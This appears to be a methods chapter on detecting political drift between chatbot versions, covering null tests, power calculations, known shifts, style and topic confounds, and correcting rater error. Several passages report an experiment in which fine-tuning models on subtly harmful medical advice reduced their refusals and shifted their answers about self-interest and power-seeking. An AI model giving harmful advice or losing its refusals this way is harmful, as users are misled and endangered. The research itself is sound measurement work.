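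Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on answers to 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100 percent while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. The main comparison was with a copy of the model trained only on correct answers. Even training on correct answers made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original model did, so in a comparison with the original, that drop would have looked like an effect of the harmful advice. Kaplan also used separate medical questions to confirm that the models had learned to give harmful advice.

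Testing several doses of harmful training data shows how the effect changes with dose, as well as whether it can be detected. For Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by 5 points at a dose of 25 percent, 15 at 50 percent, 30 at 75 percent and 43 at 100 percent. The interval for the 25 percent dose included zero, so the test could reliably detect the effect at 50 percent but not at 25 percent.

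For the null test, each model answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two samples was zero. In 40 comparisons on self-interest, the samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance alone.

Each of the 30 questions about self-interest came in six paraphrases, and Kaplan compared two models' answers to the same wording. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be similar, so Kaplan counted each question, not each paraphrase, as an independent observation. In these data, that similarity increased the variance of a comparison by up to a factor of three.

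Kaplan then measured how much each source contributed to the noise by scoring the same answers twice and comparing the paired samples. On self-interest, the LLM rater accounted for 2 to 16 percent of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73 to 96 percent, so more questions would have improved precision more than a better rater. This may not hold for politics, where two raters can disagree about what a bare "Yes" means. More questions also would not correct a rater's systematic errors.

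When a comparison showed no drift, Kaplan reported a bound on how much drift it could have missed. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 percent interval. In one such comparison, Qwen's answers at the 75 percent dose with reasoning on differed from the comparison model's by −1.2 points, with a bound of 2.9. In another, Llama trained on correct advice differed from the original by −2.2 points, with a bound of 8.6. Only the first comparison ruled out a change of 5 points.

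A political version of the experiment would need to shift models both left and right. A researcher could prepare a neutral, a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each of several thousand questions, then replace a growing share of the neutral answers with left-wing or right-wing ones. The model trained only on neutral answers would be the comparison. The same writer should produce all three sets in the same length and tone, or the training will also teach a difference in style. Kaplan's second experiment, on financial advice, had this weakness because one model wrote the prudent answers and another wrote the risky ones.

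### What published measures leave untested

Studies that measure political bias in text rarely include such controls. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, propose a checklist for measures based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It asks whether a measure:

- stays stable when the researcher makes small changes, such as paraphrasing a prompt
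- agrees with an independent measure of the same thing
- captures more than topic, style and length
- separates texts that experts agree are at opposite ends
- predicts something outside the data

Li and colleagues also rated the evidence in 17 papers from 2020 to 2025 that measure social concepts in text. Eight of these papers concern political ideology or bias. Each cell in the table gives the number of papers with full, partial and no evidence.

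| Evidence | All 17 papers | Eight political papers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition of the concept | 10, 7, 0 | 3, 5, 0 |
| Reliability or stability | 11, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 2 |
| Agreement with an independent measure | 1, 12, 4 | 0, 6, 2 |
| Discriminant validity | 0, 11, 6 | 0, 5, 3 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1, 3, 13 | 0, 1, 7 |

None of the papers that Li and colleagues rated fully showed discriminant validity, the property a drift measure needs most. Faulborn and colleagues, who tested many wordings of each question, got full credit for checking stability but only partial credit for discriminant validity. The ratings are somewhat rough, because no independent raters repeated them and Li and colleagues could judge only the checks each paper reported.

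The checklist tests discriminant validity with a regression:

score = a + Σ γ(k) · Z(k) + error

The Z(k) are features that should not affect the score, such as topic and length. If they predict the score well, the measure may be capturing them instead of the concept. Li and colleagues ran this check on a measure of gratitude in online comments and found that length and style explained about 2 percent of the variation in the score, and topic explained 78 percent.

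That is less damning than it looks, because the topic variable came from word counts, and a comment containing the word "thanks" usually is grateful. Political text has the same problem, since "pro-life" reveals the topic and often the position. Changing the topic or style directly in an experiment removes the need to separate them statistically afterwards.

### Setting up the comparison

A validation should begin by defining drift. Drift could mean a change in the average stance on 40 named propositions, equally weighted, when the user reveals nothing about their politics. It could instead mean a change in slant, in which case the measure should respond to loaded wording even when the stance stays the same.

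The researcher should also plan to report each issue separately. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven traits showed no detectable change, even though the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. A general left–right average could similarly hide a shift to the right on immigration.

The next step is to hold constant everything that is not supposed to differ: the prompts and their order, the system prompt, the temperature, any length limit, web search, the user's history and the amount of reasoning. Kaplan's test found almost no change in Qwen at the 75 percent dose with reasoning on, but found the 30-point fall with reasoning off. A change to how long a chatbot reasons by default could therefore change its answers even if the underlying model stayed the same. Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so both versions should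 run on the same server where possible.

The next step is a null test, in which the researcher runs the old version twice, ideally over several days, and treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different versions. A method that standardises the scores of the two texts it compares will fail this test and can be rejected without further testing.

### How small a change the test can detect

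The null test also shows how much noise to expect, and so how many prompts the study needs. Suppose a researcher puts 300 prompts to both versions, scores each answer from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and subtracts the old score from the new one for each prompt. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of their average is

0.4 / √300 = 0.023

A test at the usual 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors:

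2.8 × 0.023 = 0.065

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin that gives an 80 percent chance of exceeding that threshold. If the true change were 0.045, this study would detect it about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 620 prompts.

Pairing the prompts lets the study detect much smaller changes. Suppose each version's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 across prompts. If the researcher gave each version its own random set of 300 prompts, the standard error would be 0.049, and the smallest change the study could reliably detect would be 0.137, more than twice as large as with paired prompts.

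Adding paraphrases helps less than adding new questions. If the 300 prompts were 50 questions in six wordings each, and similarity between the answers tripled the variance, the smallest detectable change would rise from 0.065 to 0.11.

When a study detects no change, the same standard error can be used to estimate how large a change it might have missed. If the measured change is 0.01, the 90 percent interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.05, so the researcher can report that a change of more than 0.05 in either direction is unlikely. This is more informative than claiming that the model has not changed, which the data cannot show.

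### Shifts the measure should detect

After a satisfactory null test, the researcher can apply known shifts to the left and right. Human coders who do not know which model wrote which answer should first read a sample and confirm that the stance has moved. The persona experiments show why this check matters. Readings of a model's internal activity would be a poor substitute. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct advice alone shifted Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking, and harmful advice then added a shift about half as large.

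A good measure should place the left-trained model to the left of the neutral one and the right-trained model to its right, and the distance should grow with the amount of partisan training. It should also respond about equally to equal shifts in either direction, which a measure based on Rozado's partisan phrases may not do.

The researcher should set aside some known shifts, produced by a different method from the rest, until the measure is final. Otherwise, a measure developed only on fine-tuned models could come to rely on quirks of that fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, the training method greatly affected how far a model moved, and it may also affect how the model writes.

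Swapping the reference texts is more informative with a known shift than with a real update. When coders have confirmed that a model moved right, researchers can discard any set of references that yields a move to the left. With a real update, they have no way to tell which of two conflicting sets is right.

The equivalent check for an LLM rater is to use a different model. Dutta and colleagues repeated their study of television news with four other models, whose political leanings reportedly differ. The models used the scale differently, but the main contrasts between channels remained. A researcher measuring drift would also want to know whether the raters agree on the size of a small shift.

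### Shifts the measure should ignore

A stance score should stay the same when only the style of an answer changes. To test this, the researcher can have a language model rewrite the old version's answers to be longer, more hedged, more formal or full of lists. Coders confirm that each rewritten answer still takes the same position, and the researcher scores both sets. If hedging alone moves the average by 0.05, the researcher cannot tell whether a drift of 0.05 in a version that also hedges more reflects a change in position or just the hedging.

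The measure needs a similar test for topic, using answers that support the same policy for different reasons. Li and colleagues propose a related correction for topic and style. A language model rewrites each answer to remove its position but keep its subject, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten answer's score from the original's. They do not use this correction in their gratitude example. The correction also depends on the rewriting, because if the language model removes loaded words such as "border security" along with the position, the effect of those words will stay in the score after the subtraction.

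A change in the mix of questions can shift the average score even if the measure scores every answer correctly. Suppose a researcher samples real conversations before and after an update, and the conversations cover only two topics. A positive score means an answer leans right.

| Topic | Old share | New share | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
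| Welfare | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The old average is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.08. The new one is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.10. The chatbot therefore seems to have moved 0.18 to the right and crossed the centre. This change splits into two parts:

change = Σ [change in share × average score] + Σ [average share × change in score]

The topic-mix part is 0.3 × 0.25 + (−0.3) × (−0.2) = 0.135, and the position part is 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045. Three quarters of the apparent drift comes from people asking more about immigration and less about welfare.

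The formula uses the average of the old and new shares. The change in position would contribute 0.03 with the old shares alone and 0.06 with the new ones, so a report should state which weights it uses. The full 0.18 correctly describes how much the answers users received had changed. But only the contribution from the change in position is evidence about whether the chatbot's positions have changed, and even that could include the effect of a change of subject within a topic, such as a move from work visas to asylum.

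This effect occurs in television news. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC spent about three quarters of their airtime on crime and miscellaneous subjects, the least partisan topics on every channel. Their neutral average came partly from this mix of topics and partly from covering each topic in a less partisan way than the cable channels did. A chatbot could likewise seem to move to the centre if it began to receive more questions about uncontroversial subjects, even if it answered each question as before.

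### Hand coding and rater error

After these experiments, the researcher still needs people to code a sample of the real answers from both versions. A fixed rater's bias cancels out only if it affects both versions equally, and the style tests may have shown that it does not.

Even an accurate rater can produce misleading results. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated an analysis in which 90 percent of the automatic labels were correct. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time, because the errors were not random. Their solution is to choose texts for hand coding at random, with a known probability π, and use them to correct the rest:

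corrected label = prediction + (R / π) · (hand code − prediction)

R is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 if not. The prediction comes from a statistical model, fitted to the hand-coded texts, that relates the rater's labels to the human ones. In the simplest case, the prediction is the rater's label.

Suppose two versions of a chatbot each write 1,000 answers, and 30 percent of each set are right-wing. The new version hedges more, and the rater mistakes some of its hedged right-wing answers for neutral ones. The rater therefore counts 300 right-wing answers from the old version and 220 from the new one, a false drop of 8 percentage points.

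A coder now reads 100 randomly chosen answers from each version, so π is 0.1. The coder agrees with the rater about the old answers but finds eight right-wing answers in the new sample that the rater missed. Dividing by π makes each one count as ten, so they add 80 to the rater's 220 and the share returns to 30 percent.

The correction adds uncertainty. Its standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so another random sample of 100 might have contained five missed answers or eleven. A researcher looking for a drift of 2 or 3 points would need to code many more than 100 answers from each version.

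In real data too, much of the corrected estimate's accuracy comes from the hand codes. In one test, Egami and colleagues estimated how common misinformation was in 500 texts. The rater was 78 percent accurate, but its estimate was off by 9 points and its confidence intervals almost never contained the true share. With 100 hand codes, the correction removed the bias, and the intervals contained the true share 96 percent of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the hand codes alone. Adding a rater helps more when the rater is more accurate, so the benefit should be larger with current models than in this test.

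The method requires every text to have some chance of selection and the full set of texts to be available at the start. In a drift study, the new version's answers do not exist yet when the researcher studies the old one. A correction based only on old answers would miss the errors that a new style introduces, so each new version needs its own hand-coded sample.

Correcting for rater error can change the size of a result without changing its direction. Dutta and colleagues used the method to check which features of a television segment were associated with a more conservative score. On their 100-point scale, the correction raised the estimated effect of reinforcing Republican viewpoints from 17.1 points to 21.4.

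Human coders also make mistakes, and they often disagree about politics. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to account for this. Two people code the random sample, and an expert labels a random part of it. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which then correct the rater's. In simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using the expert's labels alone, when the coders' labels contained useful information.

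The expert has to review some of the answers the coders agree on, because both coders may have made the same mistake. Chew and Williams also note that, for subjective questions, the estimate approximates the label the expert procedure would give, not an objective truth. If everyone who settles the disagreements leans the same way politically, the correction will bias the results in the same direction.

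### Reporting engagement separately

Studies should report engagement separately, as the share of prompts on which each version takes a position. How a study handles answers that take no position can also determine whether a weak result holds. When Kaplan excluded such answers, this removed 24 to 30 percent of Llama's paired answers. The main findings held, but three marginal ones disappeared.

The researcher can test for this with one more known shift, by instructing the unchanged model to decline the one-third of questions on which its answers were furthest left and to answer the rest as before. Engagement should fall by a third, and the stance score on the remaining questions should stay the same. If that score moves to the right, either the instruction also changed the remaining answers, which coders can check, or the measure is counting refusals as a change of position.
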